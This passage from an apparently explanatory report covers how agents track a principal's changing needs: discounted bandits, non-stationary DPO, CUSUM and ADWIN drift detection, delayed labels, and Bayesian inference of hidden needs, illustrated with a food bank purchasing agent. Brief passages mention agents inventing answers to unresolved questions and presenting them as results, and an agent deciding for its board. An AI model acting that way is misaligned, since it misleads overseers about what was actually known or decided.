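Besbes and colleagues reach this rate by wiping the agent's memory on a fixed schedule. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that a sliding window and a discount on older evidence also reach it. But Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, proved that even if the world changes only once in T rounds, sliding-window UCB can still lose on the order of T^(2/3), whatever the window, while other methods lose only about √T. Over 10,000 rounds, that is roughly 460 against 100, before constants. With a short window, the agent keeps relearning what it already knew, and with a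 long one, it keeps relying on old evidence after the change.

### When nobody knows how much will change

These methods need someone to estimate V, or the number of changes, in advance, which the food bank's board can't do very well. If it knew in January how often it would change its mind, it could probably write the changes into the policy.

One solution is to let the agent learn how quickly to discount old evidence. In *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018), a second bandit algorithm adjusts how much recent data the agent uses as the job goes on. In a simulation where the limit on total change grew over time, this method lost much less reward than a sliding window whose length was set without knowing that limit.

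*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) went further with a method called MASTER. It runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when its tests detect a change. Short runs are enough to detect large changes, but small ones take longer runs. MASTER matches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the number of changes or their total size.

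The logarithmic factors in MASTER's guarantee are so large that it isn't a complete solution. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) shows that MASTER's tests can't detect anything in a job of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds, which is 3.4 million years at one order a day. Until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, its guarantee is weaker than the trivial statement that an agent can't lose more than the maximum possible amount.

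Designers still commonly set the rate in advance, which usually means guessing how often needs change. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which tests how web agents learn skills while their environment changes, includes a guarantee for a sliding window, but the designer chooses the window beforehand from a known variation budget.

### The food bank's arithmetic

Suppose volunteers rate food from both suppliers every day, and the agent records A's rating minus B's. Before June the difference averages +0.2, and afterwards it averages −0.2. Individual days vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agent keeps a discounted average of these differences and buys from A whenever the average is above zero. (Because it sees ratings for both suppliers, it doesn't need a bonus for exploring.)

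After n days of the new regime, the old ratings hold a share γⁿ of the total weight and the new ones hold the rest. The expected average is therefore

0.2γⁿ − 0.2(1 − γⁿ) = 0.2(2γⁿ − 1)

This reaches zero when γⁿ = ½, or n = log 2 / −log γ. With a discount of 0.9, n is 0.693 / 0.105 = 6.6, so the agent switches after about 7 days. With 0.98, n is 0.693 / 0.0202 = 34.3, or about 34 days.

Faster forgetting makes the agent more likely to mistake a few odd ratings for a change. The standard deviation of the discounted average is 0.5 × √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)). When γ is 0.9, this is 0.115, so the true average of 0.2 is 1.74 standard deviations above zero. If the ratings are independent and follow a bell curve, the agent picks the wrong supplier on about 4% of ordinary days. When γ is 0.98, the standard deviation is 0.050 and the true average is 3.98 standard deviations above zero, so the agent picks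 the wrong supplier on about one ordinary day in 29,000.

Each wrong day costs 0.20 units.

| Discount | Days to switch | Wrong on ordinary days | Cost of the June change | Cost of a year with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 4% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 0.003% | 6.8 | almost 0 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | 151 | almost 0 | 30.2 | almost 0 |

The last row shows what happens if the agent treats all the ratings since January 1 equally. By June it has 151 days of evidence for A, and it needs 151 days of evidence for B to cancel that out, so it switches at the end of October.

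Either kind of forgetting is much better than that. Choosing between 0.9 and 0.98 is harder. The faster agent saves 5.4 units each time the board changes its mind but loses about 3 units a year to false switches, so it does better overall if the board changes its mind more often than about once every 22 months. The slower agent loses 6.8 units, close to the 6 lost with a June 30 expiry date, but forgetting didn't require a board meeting.

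### Forgetting while training a language model

Developers can also give recent evidence more weight when they train a model on people's preferences. In *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, the training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, compared with a reference copy of the model. DPO gives a preference from three years ago the same weight as one from last week.

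Non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO, first appeared in 2024. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, to

loss = Σ −γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(h)

The sum runs over all pairs. T is the present, and t is when someone stated the preference. h measures how much more strongly the new model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does, and σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula without the γ term. Many of the experiments used 100 time steps and a discount factor of 0.95, so a preference lost half its weight in about 14 steps, and the oldest preferences kept only 0.6% of theirs.

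In these experiments, the team simulated changes of mind in three ways rather than observing them in a real group of people. It then trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the results.

In one dataset, a scoring model called PairRM chose the preferred answers up to a certain step, and another, ArmoRM, chose them after that. A second dataset switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. The third used survey questions about world affairs, with opinions that moved gradually from typical American answers to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Each test measured how often the trained model picked the answer that fitted the latest preferences.

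NS-DPO did better than the ordinary methods when preferences changed a lot. Its lead reached about 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent, because nearly all the training data then reflected the old preferences. On the survey questions, NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped. On data with no change in preferences, NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO.

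These results are encouraging, but the method had advantages that the food bank's agent wouldn't have. The theory assumes a known variation budget and data from every time step. In the helpfulness-to-safety tests, the team also used the date of the change to set the discount. This matters less because any discount from 0.5 to 0.9 gave similar final accuracy in a smaller synthetic test. Training also happens before release, so the model starts to become outdated as soon as it is released.

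*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites NS-DPO as a way to handle drift in preference data. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, applies the idea within a conversation, where someone who said they loved spicy food may later mention a stomach ache. Liao's method gives recent turns more weight in training and reduces the model's attention to older turns as it answers. That attention falls faster when a new message closely resembles an earlier one, since corrections tend to reuse the same words.

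An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 59% of the time, compared with 44.6% for ordinary DPO. Instructing the original model to put the latest request first achieved only 44.1%, so telling a model to favour recent evidence doesn't always work. But similarity is a crude signal, because, as Liao acknowledges, a user who refines an earlier preference can cause the model to forget it. At the food bank, a later request for "fresh food, and local if possible" might weaken the original request for fresh food.

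### Commitments that should not fade

Some of what an agent knows comes up rarely but stays true permanently. Suppose a donor says once, on January 10, that their money must never pay for anything containing nuts. With a daily discount of 0.98, that instruction has 0.4% of its original weight by October 10, even though nobody has withdrawn it or had a reason to repeat it.

The natural reply is to let different parts of the specification fade at different rates. Ratings of tins and vegetables could fade over weeks, the budget could last until the end of the financial year, and the donor's condition could last until the donor changes it. Liao's system does a simple version of this. The system prompt and safety rules sit in an "immutable anchor zone" and never fade. In the default mode, every other turn in the conversation loses about 6% of its pull on the model's attention with each step back.

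This works if someone sorts the instructions correctly. Like any written mandate, anything in the protected part can become outdated, and if "buy from A" is in the system prompt, forgetting won't remove it. Separate rates therefore work well for the nut rule, but people again need to review whatever doesn't fade.

Forgetting also works poorly when needs recur. The agent with a discount of 0.98 loses about 6.8 units at every seasonal switch, a loss that an evolution requirement containing the switch dates would avoid.

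### Options the agent has stopped trying

The arithmetic above assumed ratings for both suppliers every day. In a true bandit problem, the agent learns about B only by buying from B. An agent buying only from A can notice that A has become worse, but if B improves while A stays the same, it can't tell from its own records.

More reliable ratings don't free an agent from having to keep retrying options that were worse last time. This holds even in the extreme case studied in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026), where one try reveals an option's current value exactly.

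The bonus in discounted UCB makes the agent keep ordering from both suppliers, and the loss can be large. Suppose the discount is 0.98, ratings run from 0 to 1, and ξ = ½, the value in Garivier and Moulines's simulations. In an ordinary spring, when A is worth 0.70 and B 0.50, the two suppliers' scores are equal once B gets about a third of the orders. The agent then loses about 0.07 units a day, or 24 units a year. An agent that never adapted would have to buy from the wrong supplier for four months to lose as much.

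The formula is so cautious because its guarantee has to hold for very different patterns of ratings. The food bank could use a smaller bonus and give up the guarantee, or order from B every tenth day, which would lose about 7 units a year while A is better. Either way, some families get less useful food so that the food bank can gather information, and they never agreed to take part in an experiment. Burtini and colleagues describe a similar conflict in clinical trials, where running an efficient experiment can conflict with saving the patients in it.

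Volunteers could rate a sample crate from B, so the agent wouldn't have to order a whole day's food to check it. Some bandit models include an explicit penalty for this sort of feedback. The agent can also stop checking some options altogether. Zhang shows that if the total change can't exceed V and ratings are exact, the agent can safely drop any option that starts more than 2V behind the best. With V = 0.20, the food bank could ignore a third supplier worth 0.25, but it would have to keep checking B. Without a trustworthy limit on V, the agent can't safely rule out any option.

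The problem is harder when today's choice affects tomorrow's situation. Tins ordered today stay on the shelves for months and change what the food bank needs next. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, found that a simple sliding window can fail here. The agent combines observations from different times into a model of a world that never existed, in which getting from one situation to another can seem to take far longer than it really does. They fix this by having the agent consider a wider and more optimistic range of possibilities.

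### A steady supply of honest ratings

Forgetting also depends on fresh evidence to replace the old. If volunteers rate the food weekly instead of daily, an agent that applies the 0.9 discount once per rating needs about seven weeks to switch and loses about 9 units from the June change. If it still applies the discount daily, it forgets quickly but has too few ratings, so it picks the wrong supplier on about a quarter of ordinary days. Many principals will give ratings less than once a week.

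A short memory also gives the most recent raters a lot of influence. With a discount of 0.9, the last seven days of ratings hold just over half the total weight, so a week of organised complaints, or one unhappy volunteer on the rota, could lead the agent to change the supplier. Forgetting more slowly helps, but the agent then takes longer to respond to a real change.

The ratings must also measure what the principal cares about. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that people's judgments during an interaction can mislead when the consequences come later. A family may rate a box of tins highly on collection day and feel differently after a week of eating from it. Ratings can also miss a change in the board's priorities. If the rating form, like the January dashboard, still measures how much food arrived for the money, it will favour A all summer, however quickly the agent discounts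 old ratings.

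## The case for monitoring and revising only on an alarm

An agent that discounts old ratings keeps adjusting even in years when the board's priorities stay the same. With a discount of 0.9, the food bank loses about 3 units a year to these needless changes. A monitoring agent instead treats the purchasing policy as correct until the evidence against it passes a preset threshold, then raises an alarm.

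Supporters of this approach value stability. Supplier A may offer better prices to a steady customer, and volunteers can plan the shelves if they know what is coming. A rule that people rarely mention, such as the donor's ban on nuts, stays fully in force because the agent doesn't treat silence as evidence against it. Each alarm also has a date and supporting evidence, so an auditor can check why a policy came up for review. This is much harder with an average that moves slightly every day.

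All of this depends on alarms that come soon after a real change and seldom at other times.

### How CUSUM works

*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces change detection to factories in the 1920s and 1930s. Shewhart's early rule raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. It ignored earlier measurements, so it could be very slow to detect a small change. Page's *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, instead adds up the evidence from many measurements.

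CUSUM needs a description of the data before the change and another of the data after it. For the food bank, let x be the day's rating of A minus the day's rating of B. As before, x averages +0.2 until June and −0.2 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If x follows a bell curve, the agent does the following each day.

1. Work out how much better today's x fits the "after" description than the "before" one. The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which here comes to −1.6x.
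2. Add this score to a running total, W. If W falls below zero, set it back to zero.
3. Raise an alarm if W is above a threshold, b.

The first two steps amount to

W(today) = max(0, W(yesterday) − 1.6x)

Suppose W is at zero and the volunteers prefer A by 0.3. The score is −0.48, so W stays at zero. The next day they prefer B by 0.5, and W rises to 0.80. If they then prefer A by 0.4, W drops to 0.16.

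Because A resets to zero, good results in the spring can't build up and delay an alarm in the summer. That kind of buildup held back the agent that never forgot anything.

In this example, dividing W by 1.6 also gives a rough estimate of the value the food bank has lost since the change seems to have begun. This works because, when B is better, the food bank loses B's lead over A each day it stays with A.

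### False alarms and detection delay

*Detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. A lower threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms. According to Halme and Koivunen, if the threshold b equals the natural logarithm of γ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least γ days. To allow about one false alarm a year, the food bank sets b to ln(365), or 5.90.

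The delay depends on how quickly evidence builds up after the change. The average daily amount is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two descriptions, which for two bell curves with the same spread is

(difference in averages)² / (2 × standard deviation²) = 0.4² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.32

Nats measure evidence in natural logarithms. The delay is then about 5.90 / 0.32, or 18 days, and the food bank loses about 3.7 units in that time.

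This approximation is accurate only when false alarms are very rare, and the threshold rule is conservative. A closer calculation for these ratings suggests that a threshold of 5.90 would cause a false alarm about once in eight years, and the delay would still be about 18 days. A threshold near 3.9 would cause about one false alarm a year and cut the delay to about 12 days.

The rough formula gives a delay of 11 days if we accept one false alarm a month, and 26 days if we accept no more than one a decade. Avoiding false alarms therefore adds fairly little delay. Weak evidence adds much more, because halving the difference in averages cuts the daily evidence to a quarter and lengthens the delay from 18 days to 74.

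For a given rate of false alarms, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. Gary Lorden proposed judging methods by their worst-case delay in 1971 because, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, no method has the shortest delay for every possible date of change.

But this result assumes that the designer knows what the data will look like after the change. The food bank knows how its volunteers rated tins in the spring, but it can't know in January how they will rate them after an unexpected change of mind. The agent with a discount of 0.98 had no such information, so the 34 days it needed aren't quite comparable with CUSUM's 18.

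People who get too many false alarms also learn to ignore the real ones. Many hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model.

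### A detector that assumes less

*ADWIN*, short for "adaptive windowing", doesn't need a description of the future. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published it in 2007.

1. Add each new rating to a window of past ratings.
2. Try the possible ways of cutting the window into an older part and a newer part, and compare their averages.
3. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, report a change and drop ratings from the older end.
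4. Otherwise keep everything, so the window grows for as long as nothing changes.

For ratings between 0 and 1, the simplest version requires a difference of at least

√( ln(4n/δ) / 2m )

where n is the number of ratings in the window and δ is the tolerated chance of a mistake. If the two parts contain n₀ and n₁ ratings, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁. When either part is short, m is small and ADWIN needs a large difference before it reports a change.

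ADWIN therefore adjusts the window's length automatically, whereas the designer of a sliding window has to guess it. But ADWIN needs a lot of evidence, because it must guard against chance differences at every possible cut while assuming very little about the data. Even with more sensitive versions of the formula, it would typically take two to six months to detect the food bank's June change. It is better suited to a website with thousands of clicks an hour than to a charity with one rating a day.

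Detectors can also miss changes in long streams. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested detectors on simulated streams of 20,000 items, and ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one type of stream. When it did detect a change, the delay ranged from 56 to 5,320 items.

### Changes that leave no trace in the inputs

CUSUM works for the food bank only because volunteers judge the food every day. Many monitors have no such judgements and track only the *inputs*, the facts about each situation that the agent can observe directly. For the food bank, these might be prices, stock levels and the number of families who come in. The *label* is the right answer for each situation. Here, it depends on how much the board values tins and vegetables.

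If more families arrive in the winter while the board still wants volume, only the inputs have changed, which is virtual drift. The change in June was real drift, because the right answer changed for the same inputs. Mixed drift combines the two. Without labels, a monitor can detect only virtual and mixed drift, as Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*.

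A proof in Sanderink (2026), *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, makes the limit precise. Suppose a monitor sees only inputs and has to decide whether a change has happened. Its accuracy, averaged over the cases with and without a change, can be at most

½ (1 + d)

where d runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the pattern of inputs has shifted. If the inputs look the same as before, d is 0 and the monitor does no better than a coin toss. More data doesn't help, and the proof also covers monitors that add up evidence over time, including a CUSUM of inputs.

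Sanderink also tested this with images. A monitor that pooled predictions of a model's errors over 10,000 images detected when the images had become corrupted, with a score of 0.955, where 0.5 is chance. When the images stayed the same and only the correct labels changed, it scored exactly 0.500.

At the food bank, the volunteers' judgements are the labels, and they help only if they reflect what the board wants now. If the rating form still follows January's priorities, the average of x stays at +0.2 after June. The data then look the same before and after the change, so they provide 0 nats of evidence per day instead of 0.32, and the delay formula divides by zero. W keeps falling back to zero all summer, and any alarm is false.

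### Why errors are an unreliable sign

Many monitors track how often a model makes mistakes and raise an alarm when that rate rises. These monitors use labels, so Sanderink's limit doesn't apply to them, but they can still mislead. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* that a change in a model's error reliably shows whether the model needs retraining only if the best achievable error stays constant.

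If the food bank monitors only the agent's results, it could get a false alarm or miss a change that matters. If a poor harvest lowers A's value from 0.70 to 0.50 and B's from 0.50 to 0.30, the results get worse although A is still the right choice. If B improves from 0.50 to 0.90 while A stays at 0.70, the results don't change although the agent should now switch to B. Recording the difference between A's and B's ratings avoids both mistakes, but somebody has to keep rating the food that the agent isn't buying.

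Hinder and colleagues also tested eight kinds of model on 11 datasets. Virtual drift alone lowered accuracy in nearly every case, so a rise in errors often doesn't mean the right answers have changed. Their later survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), calls the connection between a model's errors and real drift "rather vague".

Oda found both false alarms and missed changes in practice. Detectors that tracked errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, and one that tracked inputs missed every change in the right answers. Oda's own monitor measures the two kinds of change separately. In 40 simulated runs, it raised no false alarms and missed no changes, but it took between 500 and 1,650 items to respond.

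### When judgements arrive late

Labels often arrive late, and some never arrive. Researchers call this delay *verification latency*, which *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the time between seeing a case and learning the right answer for it.

Oda measured how much late labels delay an alarm. The monitor took 1,300 items to detect a real drift when labels arrived promptly, 2,300 when they came 1,000 items late, and 3,300 when they came 2,000 items late, so each item of lateness added one item of delay. Late labels did not affect the detection of virtual drift, which needs no labels. If the food bank's ratings took 30 days to reach the agent, the agent's delay would grow from 18 days to 48, and the loss would rise from 3.7 units to about 9.7.

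An alarm that depends on outcomes can be useless if they take too long to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental health, where it can take months or years to learn how a patient fared. The share of the classifier's positive predictions that were right fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no monitor of its inputs gave a reliable signal. A detector that used outcomes responded quickly when they were available immediately, but with realistic delays it never raised an alarm before the simulation ended.

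Late labels can also make responding to an alarm harmful. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) describes a test on malware in which drift detectors such as ADWIN helped a great deal when labels were immediate. When labels were late, systems with these detectors caught less malware than systems without them, because by the time an alarm came, the examples used to retrain the model were out of date.

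Late answers only postpone the evidence, as long as the delay doesn't depend on the agent's choices or the answers themselves. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that the evidence becomes biased when the system's decisions determine which labels arrive. An agent that buys only from A and gets ratings only for A has this problem, even if the ratings arrive promptly.

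A monitor should show the age of its evidence beside its score. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats evidence as less adequate the longer it has been since anyone confirmed a right answer, even if nothing has changed. A month without an alarm is reassuring if new judgements came in throughout the month, but it means very little if the last one arrived months earlier.

### Indirect signs from an organisation

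A change of mind usually leaves some trace. A board that now cares about nutrition will probably talk about it, and staff may start to act differently before anyone edits the policy. An agent that can see these signs has more evidence than prices and stock levels alone, though each sign has other possible explanations.

| Sign | At the food bank | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The manager cancels an order of tins | The storeroom is full |
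| Complaints | Families ask for vegetables | One delivery was poor |
| Workarounds | Volunteers buy lettuce from petty cash | B's order form is hard to use |
| New leadership | A dietitian becomes chair | The new chair agrees with the old policy |
| Revised budget | The board adds money for refrigeration | The old fridge broke |

Hospitals have produced most of the evidence on the first three. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that the Epic Sepsis Model was giving too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the pandemic's new mix of patients may have caused the extra alerts. The complaints quickly drew attention to a problem, but the hospital's need to catch sepsis hadn't changed. In this report's terms, this looks more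 like virtual drift than real drift.

Overrides are common even when nothing has changed, so a raw count is weak evidence of change. Doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, according to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. Their most common reason was that they would measure the blood pressure again. Some wrote that they disagreed with the recommendation, and a monitor should look for comments like these.

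People often don't give a usable reason for overriding an alert. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them, and another 43.3% said only that a physician had approved the override. Fewer than 0.5% included a typed explanation, and 68% of those explanations were nonsense such as "CCCC".

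Workarounds are just as ambiguous. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, links frequent overrides to mismatched procedures, confusion about the rules, poor training and queues at the machine. Of these causes, only mismatched procedures suggest that a written rule no longer fits the work.

None of these studies tested whether overrides or complaints reliably rise after an organisation changes what it wants. The case for watching for new leadership and revised budgets is even weaker, because it rests on common sense. These signs justify reviewing a policy but are not enough on their own to justify changing it.

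### Using cheap signs to decide when to ask

*Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) combines two tests, using weak signs of change to decide when to request labels. The first test runs continuously and needs no labels. In one version, it tracks the model's uncertainty about its answers. When that uncertainty rises enough, the system requests labels for a batch of cases from before and after the suspected change and runs the second test on them.

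The second test uses these labels to confirm or reject the alarm. It trains a model on the earlier cases and checks it on the later ones, then does the reverse. It repeats this after shuffling the cases. If the model does much worse with the cases in their original order than in shuffled order, the right answers have probably changed.

This method detected every change in a stream of newsgroup messages without a false alarm, using labels for 31% of the messages. Its accuracy was 85%, against 83% for DDM, a widely used detector that needed a label for every message, and 57% for a model that nobody updated. On a dataset of people's typing patterns, it reached 88% accuracy with 14% of the labels but detected only 14% of the changes.

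The method misses any change that the first test doesn't flag. On one synthetic dataset, the right answers changed while the inputs stayed the same. The first test flagged nothing, so the system requested no labels and missed every change. DDM, which had all the labels, detected nearly every change.

The food bank could use lettuce receipts or a new board chair as the first test. When either one suggests a change, the agent asks people to compare a few crates from A and B by the board's current priorities. If the June change has happened, ten independent comparisons provide 3.2 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 25 to 1 that it has. The board could make these comparisons in one evening, although members who have just discussed the question won't give fully independent answers.

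The agent also needs some random or scheduled checks to catch changes that produce no sign. Any agent that relies on its principal's answers should consider how often to ask and how much each question burdens the principal. An agent built on a language model could also read the minutes for signs of change, if it can recognise them.

### What should follow an alarm

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, but the agent still has to find out what. Oda recommends retraining a model only if the right answers have changed. If only the inputs have changed, the model may still be correct, and if the new situation barely overlaps with the old one, the system should collect more data first. In one simulation in which only the inputs changed, a system that retrained after every alarm used 2,000 labels to gain 0.2 percentage points of accuracy.

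The food bank's board needs to set new priorities only if the need has changed. The agent can pause until people know whether it has. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts because its nurses and doctors still watched for sepsis without them. At the food bank, pausing would make sense if the agent were about to sign a year's contract with A, but not for daily orders, because having no food is much worse than having food from the wrong supplier.

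Pausing can worsen results even with a fairly good monitor. Sanderink simulated a stock-trading system that stopped trading when its recent results looked poor. The monitor told good days from bad ones moderately well, scoring 0.72, where 0.5 is guesswork. In the final 14 months of data, the system had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.93 with pauses and 1.65 without them. Scaling trades down gradually did worst, at −0.34.

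The agent can also keep working with a narrower scope. It could stop making long commitments, send each order to the manager for approval, or split its orders equally between the two suppliers. An equal split is worth 0.60 units a day under either set of priorities, so the food bank loses 0.10 a day whether or not the alarm is real. This is reasonable for a week or two but a poor permanent policy.

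If the board confirms the change, it should revise the rating form and the dashboard along with the purchasing policy. The agent then resets W to zero and starts watching for a change away from B.

The best alarm threshold also depends on what the agent does after an alarm. If it switches suppliers automatically after a false alarm, it may take another 18 days to discover the mistake, with a further loss of 3.7 units. If it only asks the board a short question, the food bank can tolerate one false alarm a month and expect to hear about a real change in about 11 days.

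## The case for predicting the new need, and how well current agents do it

Suppose the food bank announces on June 1 that it is merging with a diabetes charity. A good purchasing manager would expect fresh food to matter more and, without waiting for the merged board to rewrite the policy, would ask supplier B for prices and put off signing next year's contract with A. A manager who kept ordering tins until told to stop would be following instructions, but the board might doubt that the manager was worth the salary.

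An agent that extrapolates tries to do the same. If it correctly predicts the change on June 1, the food bank loses nothing. The food bank loses about 3.7 units before a well-tuned monitor raises an alarm, 6 if the policy lapses on June 30, and 6.8 if the agent slowly discounts old ratings. Monitoring and discounting also need a steady supply of ratings, whereas the agent can base a prediction on one sentence in the minutes.

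Asking people what they need is not always a good substitute for predicting it. A volunteer board that meets once a month has limited patience for questions about tinned food. The person the agent can reach may not know the answer. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), which is about software teams, says that when an agent works for a whole team, the person prompting it often isn't the one who knows. Sometimes nobody has an answer ready. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who used a web agent changed their minds partway through a task and had preferences they might not think to mention. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that people partly construct their preferences in context. A board member who ranks volume above nutrition in May may change that answer after an afternoon handing out boxes to diabetic families.

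Staying with A is also a bet. An agent that keeps buying tins after the merger is betting that the board's priorities haven't changed since January, and the merger has made that less likely.

Constructed preferences also make prediction difficult. If the board hasn't made up its mind in June, there is nothing yet to predict, and an agent that orders vegetables is deciding for the board. *Mind the Intent Gap* also warns that an agent invents or ignores whatever a team leaves unanswered, and delivers a result anyway. Someone who sees only the result may mistake an invented answer for a good prediction.

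### A belief about something the agent cannot see

The usual model treats the principal's need as a *hidden state*. The agent never observes it directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible need and revises the probabilities as evidence arrives. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula, Bayes' rule:

new belief in a need ∝ old belief in it × probability of the user's message if that were the need

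The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent finishes by scaling the results to add up to 1.

Used alone, this formula assumes that the need stays the same. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), for example, an ideal assistant watches a user choose in round after round while the user's hidden preference stays constant. For a need that can change, the agent must first allow for the change:

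belief before the remark = Σ (old belief in each earlier need × probability that the event turned it into this one)

It then applies Bayes' rule to the remark. In Li and colleagues' version, the hidden state stays constant until a life event changes part of it.

The food bank board's top priority is either volume or nutrition. On May 31, the agent estimates a 5% chance that the priority is already nutrition.

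1. The food bank announces the merger. The agent guesses that such a merger has a 30% chance of turning a board that wants volume into one that wants nutrition. The probability of nutrition rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.335.
2. In the minutes, a board member asks whether families are getting enough vegetables. The agent guesses that this remark would come up with probability 0.6 if the board wanted nutrition and 0.2 if it wanted volume.
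3. The two products are 0.335 × 0.6 = 0.201 and 0.665 × 0.2 = 0.133. The new probability of nutrition is 0.201 / (0.201 + 0.133), or about 0.60.

An order from B is now worth 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.62 on average, and an order from A is worth 0.58, so the agent switches to B. On average the food bank gains 0.04 units a day, but there is a 40% chance that the switch is a mistake and loses the food bank 0.20 units a day.

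The result depends heavily on the agent's guesses. If it puts the effect of the merger at 10% instead of 30%, the same remark raises the probability of nutrition to only 34%, and the agent stays with A. The agent can also count the same evidence twice. If the board member repeats the question in an email and the agent treats this as fresh evidence, its belief rises from 60% to 82%, although it has learned almost nothing new.

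Nobody has a table of these probabilities. *Rational Clarification* notes that an agent can't list every possible intention and may have no trustworthy starting beliefs. Language models can estimate the probabilities, but their estimates often change with typos and the length of the text. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models can infer a film viewer's type from ratings alone, though less well than an ideal Bayesian, but can't yet reliably use it to predict the viewer's other ratings. Small models tended to update too little, and large ones could update too much when the evidence was lopsided.

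### Old memories and indirect news

Most of the direct evidence on whether agents can make these inferences comes from tests of personal assistants. *STALE*, which Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) published in May, has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics. In each one, a user tells an assistant something, and a later remark makes it untrue without directly contradicting it. For example, someone who cycles to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The remark doesn't mention the commute, but the assistant should stop recommending cycling routes.

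Chao and colleagues call this an *implicit conflict* and distinguish two kinds. In a *co-referential* conflict, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who has said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In a *propagated* conflict, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines a different one, and the assistant has to work out the connection.

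The team placed the two remarks in separate conversations among unrelated chats, up to about 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in all. They then tested each system in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, such as whether the user still commutes by bike. They made a request that wrongly assumed it did, such as for a maintenance plan for a bike the user supposedly rides every day. And they made an ordinary request that mentioned neither fact, such as for a commuting plan for the week.

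The table gives the percentage of correct responses. Each pair of figures shows co-referential conflicts first and propagated conflicts second.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
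| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without an added memory system. It nearly always recognised the simpler conflicts when asked directly, but it went along with most of the false assumptions. People often make such assumptions in ordinary requests. For example, a manager who missed the June board meeting might write, "Since we're buying for volume, which tins should we stock up on?" An agent with Gemini's weakness would probably recommend tins without questioning the assumption.

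A real user's assumption can also be evidence that their situation has changed, though. Someone who asks for help maintaining the bike they ride every day may have recovered from the broken leg. *STALE* counts the assumption as false, which is right for its scenarios, but a deployed agent might do better to check.

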